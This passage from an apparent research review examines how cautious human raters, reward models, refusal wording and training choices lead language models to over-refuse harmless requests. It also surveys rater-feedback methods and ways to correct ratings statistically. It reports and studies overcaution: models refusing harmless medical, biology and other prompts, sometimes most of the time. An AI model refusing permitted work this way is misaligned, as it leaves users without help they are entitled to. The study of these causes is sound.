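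Real training is less extreme. The starting odds are rarely equal. For example, a system that answered the question 99% of the time before training would still answer it 70% of the time after training with a gap of −0.37. Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. And what a reward model learns from one request affects its scores for others, so it doesn't learn a separate gap for each.

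### How caution reaches harmless requests

Cautious raters do not directly cause refusals of requests they recognise as harmless. When the answer is just as helpful but adds no risk, both groups prefer it 88% of the time. Their caution can produce over-refusal only if they see a risk that isn't there, or if the reward model applies what it learned from risky requests to harmless ones that look similar.

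The second route depends on the mix of training pairs. Suppose 70% of the raters are cautious, and the reward model can't distinguish borderline painkiller questions from harmless ones, so it gives them all the same score gap between answering and refusing. If 90% of the training pairs are borderline, 45% of all choices favour answering and the gap is −0.18. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the system then answers only 14% of the harmless questions. If half of the pairs are borderline, 64% of choices favour answering and the system answers nearly everything, including the borderline questions. The system switches from mostly answering to mostly refusing when the borderline share rises above about 80%.

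### When cautious raters judge particular topics

A rater pool that is balanced overall can still produce a model that refuses far more often in one subject than in another. Suppose half of a project's raters are cautious, but they make up 70% of those judging medical requests and 30% of those judging cybersecurity requests. For equally risky borderline requests, complying scores 0.37 lower than refusing in medicine and 0.37 higher in cybersecurity. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds of complying and refusing, the model refuses 98% of the medical requests and 2% of the cybersecurity ones.

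Random assignment would have given a gap of zero and a refusal rate of 50% for both topics. If the test contains equal numbers of both kinds of request, the lopsided model also refuses 50% of them overall, so a developer who looks only at the overall rate will miss the problem. More ratings from the same teams would reinforce the wrong pattern in the reward model.

Some early data collection may have linked raters to topics in this way. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) had people try to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot, then trained a harmlessness model on the same people's judgments of which replies were less harmful. If cautious people chose certain subjects more often, the model could have learned to score cautious replies higher on those subjects, though nobody has shown that this happened.

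### Raters who split between complying and refusing

The derivation assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' split. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that real reward models often do not. The paper examines two datasets of general chatbot requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters per pair. Not counting slight preferences, raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

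Few of these disagreements were about whether to refuse. In samples the researchers read, one answer complied and the other refused in 5% of MultiPref disagreements and 4% of HelpSteer2 disagreements, or roughly 2% and 1% of all pairs. Raters disagreed much more often about length or format. In another 20% of the MultiPref disagreements, both answers were refusals and raters differed over which kind was better. Because there are so few choices between complying and refusing, a handful of raters may decide most of what a model learns from those choices.

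Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models and measured the score gaps on new pairs. One model, trained on combined helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5, scored two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, and still 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. For Bradley–Terry models, the size of the score gap identified disputed pairs slightly less well than guessing, even when they were trained on every individual rating instead of a majority vote.

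A narrow majority in favour of refusing could therefore produce a lead much larger than 0.37 points. However, Zhang and colleagues measured this across all kinds of disagreement, and most of those pairs were unrelated to safety.

### Human safety ratings at OpenAI

The best-documented case of human safety data producing over-refusal comes from Mu and colleagues. Their raters knew the company's policies and had labelled similar requests for several months. For each request, a rater generated four answers and scored them from 1 to 7. These ratings made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, and the rest was about helpfulness.

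The first model trained this way refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The researchers traced this to a shortage of comparisons in which a refusal was rated low. Only a third of the harmless requests came with a low-rated refusal, and across the dataset good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team then replaced one imperfect answer to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50 and trained again.

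They compared the corrected model with one trained only on helpfulness data and another trained with rule-based rewards. In the rule-based method, a language model checks simple statements about an answer, such as whether it refuses or criticises the user, and a formula converts the results into points that are added to the reward model's score. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

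| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Even after the correction, the model trained on human safety ratings refused 15% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the model trained with rule-based rewards. The gap was smaller on the harmless prompts in XSTest, a public test with questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", where the two models refused 4.5% and 0.5% respectively.

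These results are weak evidence about raters' caution, which OpenAI did not measure in this study. The first failure would have occurred even with perfectly calibrated raters, because the problem was which answers they were given to compare. Besides using a different source of judgments, the rule-based method used synthetic training answers and added its points directly during reinforcement learning. The proportion of training requests that called for refusal also affected how often the model over-refused.

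*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's later shift from training models to decide whether to refuse a request to training them to make the answer itself safe. OpenAI trained o3 with the older method and GPT-5 Thinking with the newer one. It also compared the methods in two smaller models that differed only in their safety training.

The harm-weight formula suggests why a safe partial answer could make raters' caution matter less. Suppose a third answer to the painkiller question gives the daily limit but omits overdose details. Compared with refusing, it adds 1.5 units of helpfulness and 0.3 units of risk. Tolerant raters prefer it to the refusal 77% of the time and cautious raters 65% of the time. Both groups also prefer it to the full answer, so they agree on the best of the three options even though they disagree about whether the full answer is better than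 refusing.

### Models trained on different labels

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained separate models on ratings from different social groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then tuned seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

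Models tuned on women's ratings produced text that scored 0.035 lower on the study's toxicity measure (*p* = 0.002). Tuning on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to no tuning, so the effect of the raters' gender was about a seventh of the effect of tuning itself.

Ali and colleagues did not measure refusals. Refusals are rarely toxic, so more refusals could explain part of the difference, but so could politer answers. Gender is also a poor substitute for measured caution. Raters of the same gender agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 for both women and men), and sorting people by their own thresholds should produce groups that differ far more. Each person also rated only five answers, so the women's and men's data may not have covered the same items equally.

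*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) tests more closely how labels affect refusals, by holding the pairs of answers fixed and changing only the labels. The same language model was used to produce two sets of labels. For the first set, it recorded features of each request and answer, such as the topic and whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, and eight written rules turned these features into a preference. For the second, it read the rules as plain text and judged each answer directly. The two sets differed on 93 of 443 pairs (21%).

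The researchers trained the model Gemma-4-12B five times on each set of labels, then tested it on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 655 toxic prompts, all from the OR-Bench benchmark.

| Labels | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Features and rules | 40.5% | 85.0% |
| Direct judgment | 45.6% | 84.8% |

Reversing a fifth of the labels changed the refusal rate for harmless prompts by 5.1 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5) and had no detectable effect on refusals of toxic ones. This fits the expectation that labels matter most for requests that are neither plainly safe nor plainly dangerous. The change is far smaller than the swing from 2% to 98% in the derivation, which isn't surprising because only 443 pairs were acting on a model whose behavior was already well established, and the test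 prompts differed from the training prompts.

The difference may have little to do with caution. In a third version, the rules stayed the same, but the language model reread the request alongside each answer, so it could interpret the same request in two ways. The trained model then refused 44.6% of harmless prompts, almost as many as with direct judgment. Inconsistent reading of requests can apparently raise refusals by about 4 percentage points even when the rules for weighing harm don't change. Lyu and Rahmani call the comparisons exploratory. Their intervals cover only the variation between training runs, and they identified refusals with a simple search for refusal phrases in the first 400 characters.

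### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal varies widely between models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models for both over-refusal and unsafe answers to toxic prompts. These are some of its results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
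| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If models differed only in their thresholds for refusing, those that refused more harmless prompts would give fewer unsafe answers, but across the 21 models the two rates were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.03). Airavata did worse than Qwen on both measures, which a difference in threshold can't explain. More tolerant raters would therefore not be enough by themselves to make Airavata perform as well as Qwen.

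Most of these models are small and some are several years old. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the latest commercial models it tested seldom refuse the harmless prompts in older tests but still refuse some in harder tests. On the difficult part of OR-Bench, Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of harmless prompts. A separate classifier blocked 17.4% before they reached the model, and the model itself refused 6.2%. Preference data used to train the model could affect only the 6.2%, unless the developer used the same ratings to build the classifier.

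Over-refusal can also be concentrated in a single field. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology prompts in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%, though there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 refused only one of 180 trials across all levels of risk. Claude's pattern is more likely to come from a deliberate company policy on biological weapons than from a cautious team of biology raters.

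*BioFirewall* (2026) tests models on both harmless biological sequences and stand-ins for toxins, so a model's threshold for refusing can be separated from its discrimination, or how well it tells the two apart. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of 100 harmless sequences and 57 of 100 toxin stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. Sonnet and Opus have similar overall refusal rates, at 47% and 44.5%, but if each refusal is counted as flagging a toxin, discrimination is about 0.5 for Sonnet and 1.5 for Opus.

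Published refusal rates depend on how researchers recognise a refusal. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) screened nearly 219,000 answers that a language model had labelled as refusals and found that 36.5% probably weren't. Many of these were long, hedged or off-topic. People who reviewed a sample of the suspected errors agreed with the screening 89% of the time. The mistakes were concentrated in a few models' answers, so they could distort comparisons between models.

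### Causes of over-refusal other than raters' caution

A model can refuse harmless requests even if every label it learned from was correct. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. Two of the models learned to refuse more than 90% of toxic prompts, and the smallest learned to refuse about 75%. Refusals of harmless prompts that only sounded toxic also rose, to more than 20%.

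Lu and colleagues attribute this to the way training on one prompt affects responses to others. Each example changes the model's weights, which makes the same response more likely for other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes them. "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" is harmless, but the models processed prompts of this kind much like toxic ones, so every refusal in the training data also pushed the model toward refusing them. Refusal also became somewhat more likely for ordinary prompts. For one about hurricanes, its probability was about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

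The training data in that experiment had no examples of helpful answers to harmless lookalikes. Such examples might have limited the problem, but Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* that they may not be enough. In one Llama model, harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes were visibly separate in the middle layers but increasingly overlapped in later ones. The weight changes that harmful prompts produced were also more similar to those that would teach the model to refuse a lookalike than to those that would teach it to answer. The evidence for the overlap comes largely from two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences that the model still uses.

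The wording of refusals also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed how the training answers worded the refusal but kept the harmful prompts and the decision to refuse them the same. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. The table shows the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B complied with.

| Training answers to harmful prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts | Harmful prompts (two tests) |
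|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal sentence, then the reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Stock refusal sentence only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 4% and 5% |

Dropping the stock sentence increased compliance with harmless prompts by 32 percentage points, but also slightly increased compliance with harmful ones. Kim and Kim suggest that models learn to associate a fixed opening such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" with alarming words, whereas an explanation ties the refusal to what the user wants to do. Two projects whose raters have identical thresholds could therefore produce models with very different refusal rates if only one project's template begins every refusal with an apology.

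Developers can also choose a harm weight themselves. For Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, two reward models scored answers to questions about images, one for harmlessness and the other for helpfulness. The researchers then ranked the answers by

$$S = w \times \text{harmlessness} + (1-w) \times \text{helpfulness}$$

and chose *w* by testing on held-out data. Dividing by 1 − *w* shows that the implied harm weight is *w*/(1 − *w*), in units of the two standardised scores. A *w* of 0.5 corresponds to the tolerant rater's harm weight of 1, and a *w* of 0.75 to the cautious rater's harm weight of 3. One setting can therefore have as much influence as replacing the whole pool of raters.

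A trained model's refusals can also vary with the language of the prompt. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of online text, such as English and German, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. In the languages with little text, a measure of harmfulness based on the models' internal activity still separated most harmful prompts from harmless ones. But scores for both kinds of prompt were lower, so fewer harmful prompts reached the level that triggers a refusal. The same raters' judgments had in effect produced different refusal thresholds in different languages.

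A prompt's framing can also greatly affect how often a model refuses. In *RefusalBench*, one change of framing raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

### An experiment that would isolate raters' caution

No published study appears to have sorted raters by measured caution, trained a model on each group's judgments and compared refusals. Lyu and Rahmani changed the labels without measuring anyone's caution, and Ali and colleagues compared social groups without measuring refusals. An experiment that closed the gap could work as follows:

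1. Recruit 200 raters and measure each one's caution with the same 100 borderline items, along with some clear cases and repeats. Drop people who contradict themselves on clear cases.
2. Form five teams of ten from the most cautious quarter and five from the most tolerant quarter, matched on how well they discriminate on the clear cases. Form five more teams at random.
3. Give every team the same 2,000 new pairs of answers, with three raters per pair, and assign the pairs at random within the team. Include requests that are harmful, borderline, and harmless but alarming.
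4. Train a reward model on each team's choices, then use it to train a copy of the same chat system with the same KL penalty. Repeat each run with several random seeds.

If caution varies as much as in Homan and colleagues' pool, the most cautious and most tolerant quarters of raters would differ by about 3.6 logits on average. The random teams show how much refusal rates vary when caution differs only by chance. Each kind needs several teams because a single cautious team might also happen to be older or less familiar with AI, and more training runs would not reveal that.

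The reward models should be tested before the expensive last step. *RewardBench* (2024) includes harmless prompts, where an answer should score higher than a refusal, and harmful prompts, where a refusal should score higher. Borderline pairs would have to be added, since the teams should differ most on them. Testing the finished chat systems on 1,319 harmless prompts, as in Lyu and Rahmani's test, would fairly reliably detect a difference of about 5 percentage points between two models. Any external classifier should be switched off, and people should check a sample of the apparent refusals.

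Comparing refusal rates across kinds of request would help distinguish the causes. If models trained on cautious teams' labels refuse more borderline requests but no more harmless ones, they have learned the teams' caution without extending it to harmless requests. If they also refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and both kinds of team had judged those requests safe to answer, the reward model or the chat system has overgeneralised. If all the models refuse these lookalikes equally often, the similarity of the prompts or the wording of the refusals is a better explanation. Training more models with 30%, 50% and 70% of the labels from cautious teams could test whether refusals rise as steeply near an even split as the derivation predicts.

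A cheaper version of the experiment would need no new raters. Researchers could take answer pairs that already have helpfulness and risk scores, use the formula to generate one set of choices with a harm weight of 1 and another with a weight of 3, and train a model on each set. This would test how preference labels lead a model to refuse, but not whether people who flag many borderline items also choose refusals more often when they compare two answers.

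## Training raters and giving each one feedback on their caution

A project that applies a written policy can try to correct raters' caution before it collects most of its data. It measures each rater against the policy, tells them where they differ, and measures again. Language testers have worked this way for decades. In *Exploring bias analysis as a tool for improving rater consistency*, Wigglesworth (1993) used Rasch analysis to look for biases in individual raters' scoring of a speaking test, such as harshness on one version of the test or one marking criterion. Wigglesworth then showed the raters their own results and checked their next round of scoring for changes.

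### One round of feedback

For safety data, a round could work as follows:

1. Choose anchor items, mostly borderline, with some clear cases. Several experts rate them independently under the policy and write down their reasons.
2. Mix the anchors into raters' ordinary work, so that nobody treats them differently.
3. Estimate each rater's caution with a Rasch model, fixing the experts' average at zero instead of the raters' average. A positive value then means that a rater is more cautious than the experts.
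4. Send each rater a private report.
5. Discuss the items on which raters and experts disagree, and revise the policy if it turns out to be unclear.
6. Measure everyone again on new anchors. Reusing the old ones would reward raters for remembering the answers.

*Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment* (Eckes, 2020) used the same kind of fixed zero point for a German listening test. Nine trained raters and one expert each marked up to 3,000 short answers as right or wrong, and Eckes set the expert's severity at zero. A separate analysis measured how often each rater matched the expert. The raters differed significantly in severity even though they all worked from the same list of correct answers. A safety policy can't list every acceptable answer, so raters applying one will probably differ more.

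*Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training*, which is about people who rate crews, recommends asking raters about their unexpected ratings as well as telling them which ones were unexpected. Safety projects should do the same, partly because the answers may show that a rater misread the task, in which case feedback about caution would be the wrong remedy.

### A sample report

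Suppose that a rater at the experts' level of caution would flag about half of the borderline anchors. An invented rater, number 27, might get this table:

| Anchor items | Number | Flags expected | Your flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline: medicine | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Borderline: self-harm | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Borderline: cybersecurity | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Borderline: politics | 20 | 10 | 11 |
| All borderline | 80 | 40 | 56 |
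| Clearly harmful | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clearly harmless | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A short message would explain it:

> You flagged 16 more borderline items than we would expect under the policy. Your estimated caution is +0.85 logits, and the true value is probably between +0.4 and +1.3. Half of the extra flags were on medical questions. You agreed with the experts on all the clear cases. Please reread the eight attached medical items, with the experts' reasons, and tell us where you think the experts or the policy is wrong.

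Rater 27 flagged 70% of the borderline items, so their estimated caution is ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.24. The message gives the size of the difference because a rater told only "you are too cautious" has to guess how far to move. If rater 27 flagged 28 of the next 80 borderline items, their caution would be about −0.6, and they would have over-corrected.

*Rater Feedback* (Sundqvist and Sandlund, 2024) provides a similar template for people who assess spoken language. The template begins with a letter about the training and the kind of feedback available, then gives each rater's results under a code.

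Suppose instead that rater 27 flags 46 of 80 new items after the discussion. Their estimated caution falls from 0.85 to 0.30, but the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.1 to 1.2, so the improvement could be due to chance. Projects can judge the average effect of feedback more reliably than its effect on any one rater. If 30 raters all changed by the same amount, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.06. Projects also need some raters who get no feedback, because people with extreme first estimates tend to score closer to average the second time even without it.

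### What trials of feedback have found

The best evidence on severity comes from a randomised trial by Huang and Chen (2022), *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, in which 93 people with no rating experience received individual feedback once, twice or not at all. Both feedback groups ended up less extreme in their severity or leniency than the control group. The scores of the group that got feedback twice also followed the Rasch model's predictions more closely (less misfit) than those of the group that got it once. The reduction in severity and leniency lasted in the two-round group, and the reduction in misfit lasted in the one-round group. A safety project should therefore probably plan at least two rounds.

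Raters can also get feedback while they work. In two experiments reported in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, Attali (2020) gave newly trained raters immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored, and they became more accurate than raters who got none. A structured form listing a response's strengths and weaknesses worked at least as well as a written explanation. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* also recommends giving feedback straight after rating, citing a 2011 paper by Knoch. Part of the benefit of training may come from practice alone. *Rater training* compared the components of a common training method and found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy and that feedback on those ratings improved it further.

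Other results are less encouraging. *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment* (Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues, 2007) studied online self-training for eight people who mark English essays. According to a review in *An evaluation of an online rater training program* (Knoch, Fairbairn and Huisman, 2016), the raters improved little, although those who liked the programme improved more. The review also describes *Re-training writing raters online*, in which one group of 16 raters retrained online and another face to face. Both groups improved, the online group slightly more, but they scored the same 70 essays before and after retraining, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with them.

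Training can also make raters more consistent without making their thresholds more similar. In *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, raters ranked students' performances more consistently after training, but the differences in their severity grew. A safety project that checked only whether raters ranked items in the same order would have judged this training successful.

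### Four and a half years of feedback to interviewers

In *Getting on the Same Page*, Hartwell and Campion (2016) followed 118 interviewers at a large organisation who rated job applicants on a seven-point scale. Once a year, each interviewer received a spreadsheet showing the average rating each interviewer had given, listed under anonymous codes, and the overall average. Managers saw the results too, but attached no rewards or penalties to them. The interviewers already had 12 hours of training a year and detailed descriptions of what each part of the scale meant.

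After the first report, interviewers who had been one standard deviation more lenient than average lowered their average rating from 5.52 to 5.44. Those who had been one standard deviation more severe raised theirs from 5.20 to 5.23. Hartwell and Campion calculated that regression to the mean alone would have produced averages of 5.47 and 5.21, so the feedback can account for a change of only 0.03 points in the lenient group and 0.02 in the severe group. Even these small changes might have another cause, because the study had no comparison group without feedback.

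The table covers all three reports. The agreement rows include only interviewers with ratings from every period. The other rows include everyone who worked in a given period, so staff changes affect those figures.

| | Before feedback | After report 1 | After report 2 | After report 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.34 | 5.34 | 5.26 | 5.24 |
| Standard deviation of interviewers' averages | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
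| Average gap between two interviewers of one applicant | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Correlation between those two interviewers | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Most of the gain in agreement came after the first report, and the correlation fell again after the third. The interviewers also became stricter as a group. This feedback can't correct a group-wide shift, because it compares each person with the group's average, which shifts too. If every safety rater became half a logit more cautious, reports based on the pool's average would show no change for any of them. A fixed set of expert-rated anchors would reveal the shift, as long as the project keeps some old anchors in use whenever it adds new ones.

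Hartwell and Campion suggest that lenient interviewers changed more than strict ones because hiring a bad employee is a visible mistake, whereas nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done. Safety raters may face a similar imbalance, since a dangerous answer they passed can cause a scandal, while a needless flag seldom attracts attention. If feedback moves tolerant raters more than cautious ones, it will make the pool more cautious. To counter this, feedback reports should show needless flags as prominently as missed harms.

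### Choosing and testing safety raters

Published accounts of safety rating describe different ways of choosing and preparing raters. Mu and colleagues used experienced raters who already knew OpenAI's policies. Wang and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, for Google's study of AI-generated images. They sought a range of social backgrounds and required no specialised knowledge. The DICES team removed raters for poor work only after those raters had finished. It is unclear whether any developer tells individual raters how cautious they are.

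Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write that large educational testing companies employ big pools of trained raters, many of them long-term, while AI developers often use crowdworkers or temporary experts, who may have less training and motivation. In a small pool, a few unusual raters can noticeably change the labels.

They suggest flagging raters whose severity is below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th, so that the project can help them improve. This flags 5% of the pool however much the raters differ. If caution has a standard deviation of 1.4 logits, as in Homan and colleagues' data, a rater is flagged only at about 2.7 logits from the average. In a well-trained pool with a standard deviation of 0.2, a difference of 0.4 is enough. A rule based on distance from the experts, taking the standard error into account, would avoid this problem and also work when the whole pool is too cautious.

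Testing organisations often make new raters pass a test before they start. Knoch and colleagues report that trainees for Aptis, the British Council's English test, practise on 15 samples for each task and then rate 40 speaking and 40 writing performances. A similar test for safety raters, with 40 borderline items, would measure each rater's caution with a standard error of about 0.32 logits. It would detect most raters who are a full logit from the standard, but only about a third of those half a logit away. The test should contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless items, so that it doesn't favour cautious raters.

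Rejecting everyone who fails could also change the ethnic makeup of the pool. In Homan and colleagues' data, South Asian raters were about 1.9 logits more cautious than White raters. Suppose the experts' standard matched the average White rater's caution, caution within each group had a standard deviation of 1.4 logits, and the project accepted anyone within one logit of the standard. About 52% of White applicants would pass, compared with 24% of South Asian applicants. Giving people feedback and a second test before rejecting them might reduce this gap, since these figures are for people who had no such feedback.

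### Instructions and answer formats

Before correcting individual raters, a project should check whether its instructions are producing the differences between them. Wang and colleagues report that guidelines influenced which images raters flagged and what moral reasons they gave. Raters also had concerns that the categories of bias, sexual content and violence didn't cover. They mentioned fear more often than any other emotion, in 233 comments, some about images that didn't count as harmful. One rater found an image scary because most people would take the red paint in it for blood. If a feedback report treated every flag of this kind as an error, the project would miss evidence that its categories were incomplete.

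Examples may do as much as formal training. Davis (2014) had experienced teachers score spoken English using only example responses, before they had received any training or seen the scoring guide. Their severity and consistency were already typical of language tests in actual use, and training then increased their agreement. Involving raters in writing the guide can also help. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites a study in which agreement rose after the researchers revised a rating scale to reflect new raters' discussions. For safety data, the most useful examples would be pairs of similar borderline requests, one safe to answer and one not, with the reason for the difference.

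Whether raters score answers individually or compare them also affects the labels, even when the same raters judge the same items. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's data, half from its helpfulness set and half from its harmlessness set. Each student scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers in each pair or declared a tie.

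| Comparison | Same preference |
|---|---|
| Two students, both choosing directly | 59% |
| Two students, preferences inferred from their scores | 54% |
| One student, direct choice against own scores | 60% |

Students agreed with themselves across formats about as often as they agreed with each other when choosing directly. Some of the mismatches were small, such as a tie in one format and a slight preference in the other. If a tie counts as a match with either choice, students agreed with themselves 88% of the time. The disputed items also differed between formats, with an overlap score of 0.25, where 1 means complete overlap. The students were judging "quality", which they could interpret as they liked, so the results might differ for safety judgments.

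Feedback based on safe-or-unsafe labels may therefore have little effect on pairwise choices. Rater 27 might learn to label more medical answers safe and still choose the refusal whenever one is available. A project that trains its reward model on pairwise choices should measure raters' caution using pairs in which the more helpful answer is also the riskier one.

### Does agreement mean better judgment?

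Critics can object that feedback only teaches raters to imitate a standard that somebody else chose. Volkov, Chang and colleagues (2014) proposed an online system for comparing raters' scores with experts' scores on a Canadian English test. They cite earlier research which concluded that training people to use experts' standards makes their ratings more like the experts', but that would be true even if the experts' standards were bad.

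Raters can also give the same score for different reasons. Han's *Rater Cognition in L2 Speaking Assessment* describes a study in which 32 trained raters of an English exam explained their scores afterwards. They had paid attention to different aspects of the criteria and applied different standards. Similarly, two safety raters might flag the same answer about painkillers, one because it omits a warning about liver damage and the other because it mentions an overdose at all. They would disagree about the same answer with the warning added.

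The earlier signal-detection example shows how much agreement can exaggerate improvement. The cautious and tolerant raters discriminated equally well, but they disagreed on about 24% of items even if they formed the same impression of each one. Suppose that feedback moves both thresholds to 1, halfway between the old ones. The disagreement disappears, but with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items their accuracy rises only from 81% to 84%, and neither rater has become better at telling the two kinds apart. Researchers who want to know whether judgment has improved should therefore report discrimination on new items separately from agreement.

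Hartwell and Campion found something similar when they simulated nearly 9,600 interviews. They added differences in leniency about as large as those the first report seemed to remove, and the correlation between ratings and later job performance stayed at 0.41. But when the organisation hired only the top tenth of applicants, the added differences changed about 9% of the people hired. Bringing raters' thresholds closer together can therefore make decisions about borderline cases more uniform without making the ratings any better at predicting what matters.

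A developer can reply that the purpose of a policy is to make decisions uniform. If two people ask nearly the same question about painkillers, their answers shouldn't depend on which raters judged similar questions. Users can also criticise a published policy, which they couldn't do if the standard emerged from the habits of unknown raters. These are good reasons to correct raters who depart from a rule the policy clearly states.

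Feedback is harder to justify when the policy doesn't settle the case. A rule against "content that could facilitate self-harm" doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. The experts who label the anchors have to decide, so feedback teaches raters the experts' own risk tolerance as if it were the policy. The DICES specialists were stricter than the crowd, so training that crowd to match them would raise the share of conversations labelled unsafe by 26 percentage points. The ratings don't show that the specialists' threshold is better, and a model trained on the new labels might refuse more harmless requests.

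The reply also assumes that raters must share one threshold for the model to have one, but a developer could let raters apply their own thresholds, record who gave each rating, and decide afterwards how much apparent harm should lead to a refusal. Feedback makes this harder because once raters have learned the experts' standard, their ratings no longer show what they would have thought without it. Projects that use feedback can limit this loss by storing every rater's first independent judgments, including those the experts considered wrong.

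## Adjusting, weighting and filtering ratings after collection

A project that already has its ratings, or wants to keep raters' own thresholds on record, can correct the data instead of trying to change how raters judge. This correction matters most for small panels. If cautious raters flag a borderline item 80% of the time and tolerant raters flag it 20% of the time, the majority label from three raters depends heavily on how many of them are cautious.

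| Panel | Chance that the majority flags the item |
|---|---|
| Three cautious | 90% |
| Two cautious, one tolerant | 70% |
| One cautious, two tolerant | 30% |
| Three tolerant | 10% |

If half the pool is cautious, half is tolerant, and the project randomly assigns three raters to each item, about one item in eight gets only cautious raters and another one in eight gets only tolerant ones. Projects can correct for this in four ways, each of which requires treating somebody's risk threshold as the right one.

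| Correction | Whose threshold counts as right |
|---|---|
| Subtract each rater's estimated caution | Whoever is at zero on the caution scale, usually the pool's average rater |
| Weight raters by estimated accuracy | Whoever supplies the reference standard, often the pool's majority |
| Reweight the panel to a target population | That population, on average |
| Remove raters | The raters who remain |

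### Subtracting each rater's caution

In the Rasch model, a group of raters that flags a borderline item 80% of the time has a caution of ln(0.8/0.2), or +1.39 logits, and a group that flags it 20% of the time has a caution of −1.39. Subtracting each group's caution from the log-odds of its flag rate gives zero for both, which implies that an average rater would flag the item half the time.

Under the correction, an item with only three votes counts as unsafe if it gets more flags than those three people would give a borderline item on average.

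| Panel | Average flags on a borderline item | Flags needed | Chance of an "unsafe" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cautious | 2.4 | 3 | 51% |
| Two cautious, one tolerant | 1.8 | 2 | 70% |
| One cautious, two tolerant | 1.2 | 2 | 30% |
| Three tolerant | 0.6 | 1 | 49% |

The correction fixes the uniform panels but doesn't change the mixed ones, because the number of flags needed must be a whole number. It works better with more raters. With 18 cautious and 9 tolerant raters, a plain majority would flag the item about 90% of the time and the corrected rule about 45%. A project with three ratings per item should therefore keep the estimated harm score instead of converting it to "safe" or "unsafe". That score is still very uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.4 logits.

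Subtracting each rater's risk tolerance makes raters comparable, but it doesn't show that the level of caution chosen as the zero point is right. If a project moves zero from the rater pool's average to the average of experts who are one logit more cautious, an item with a 50% flag rate rises to 73%.

For pairwise choices, a project would have to estimate each rater's harm weight and replace it with a common one. In the painkiller example, a common weight of 2 makes the answer and the refusal equally likely to win.

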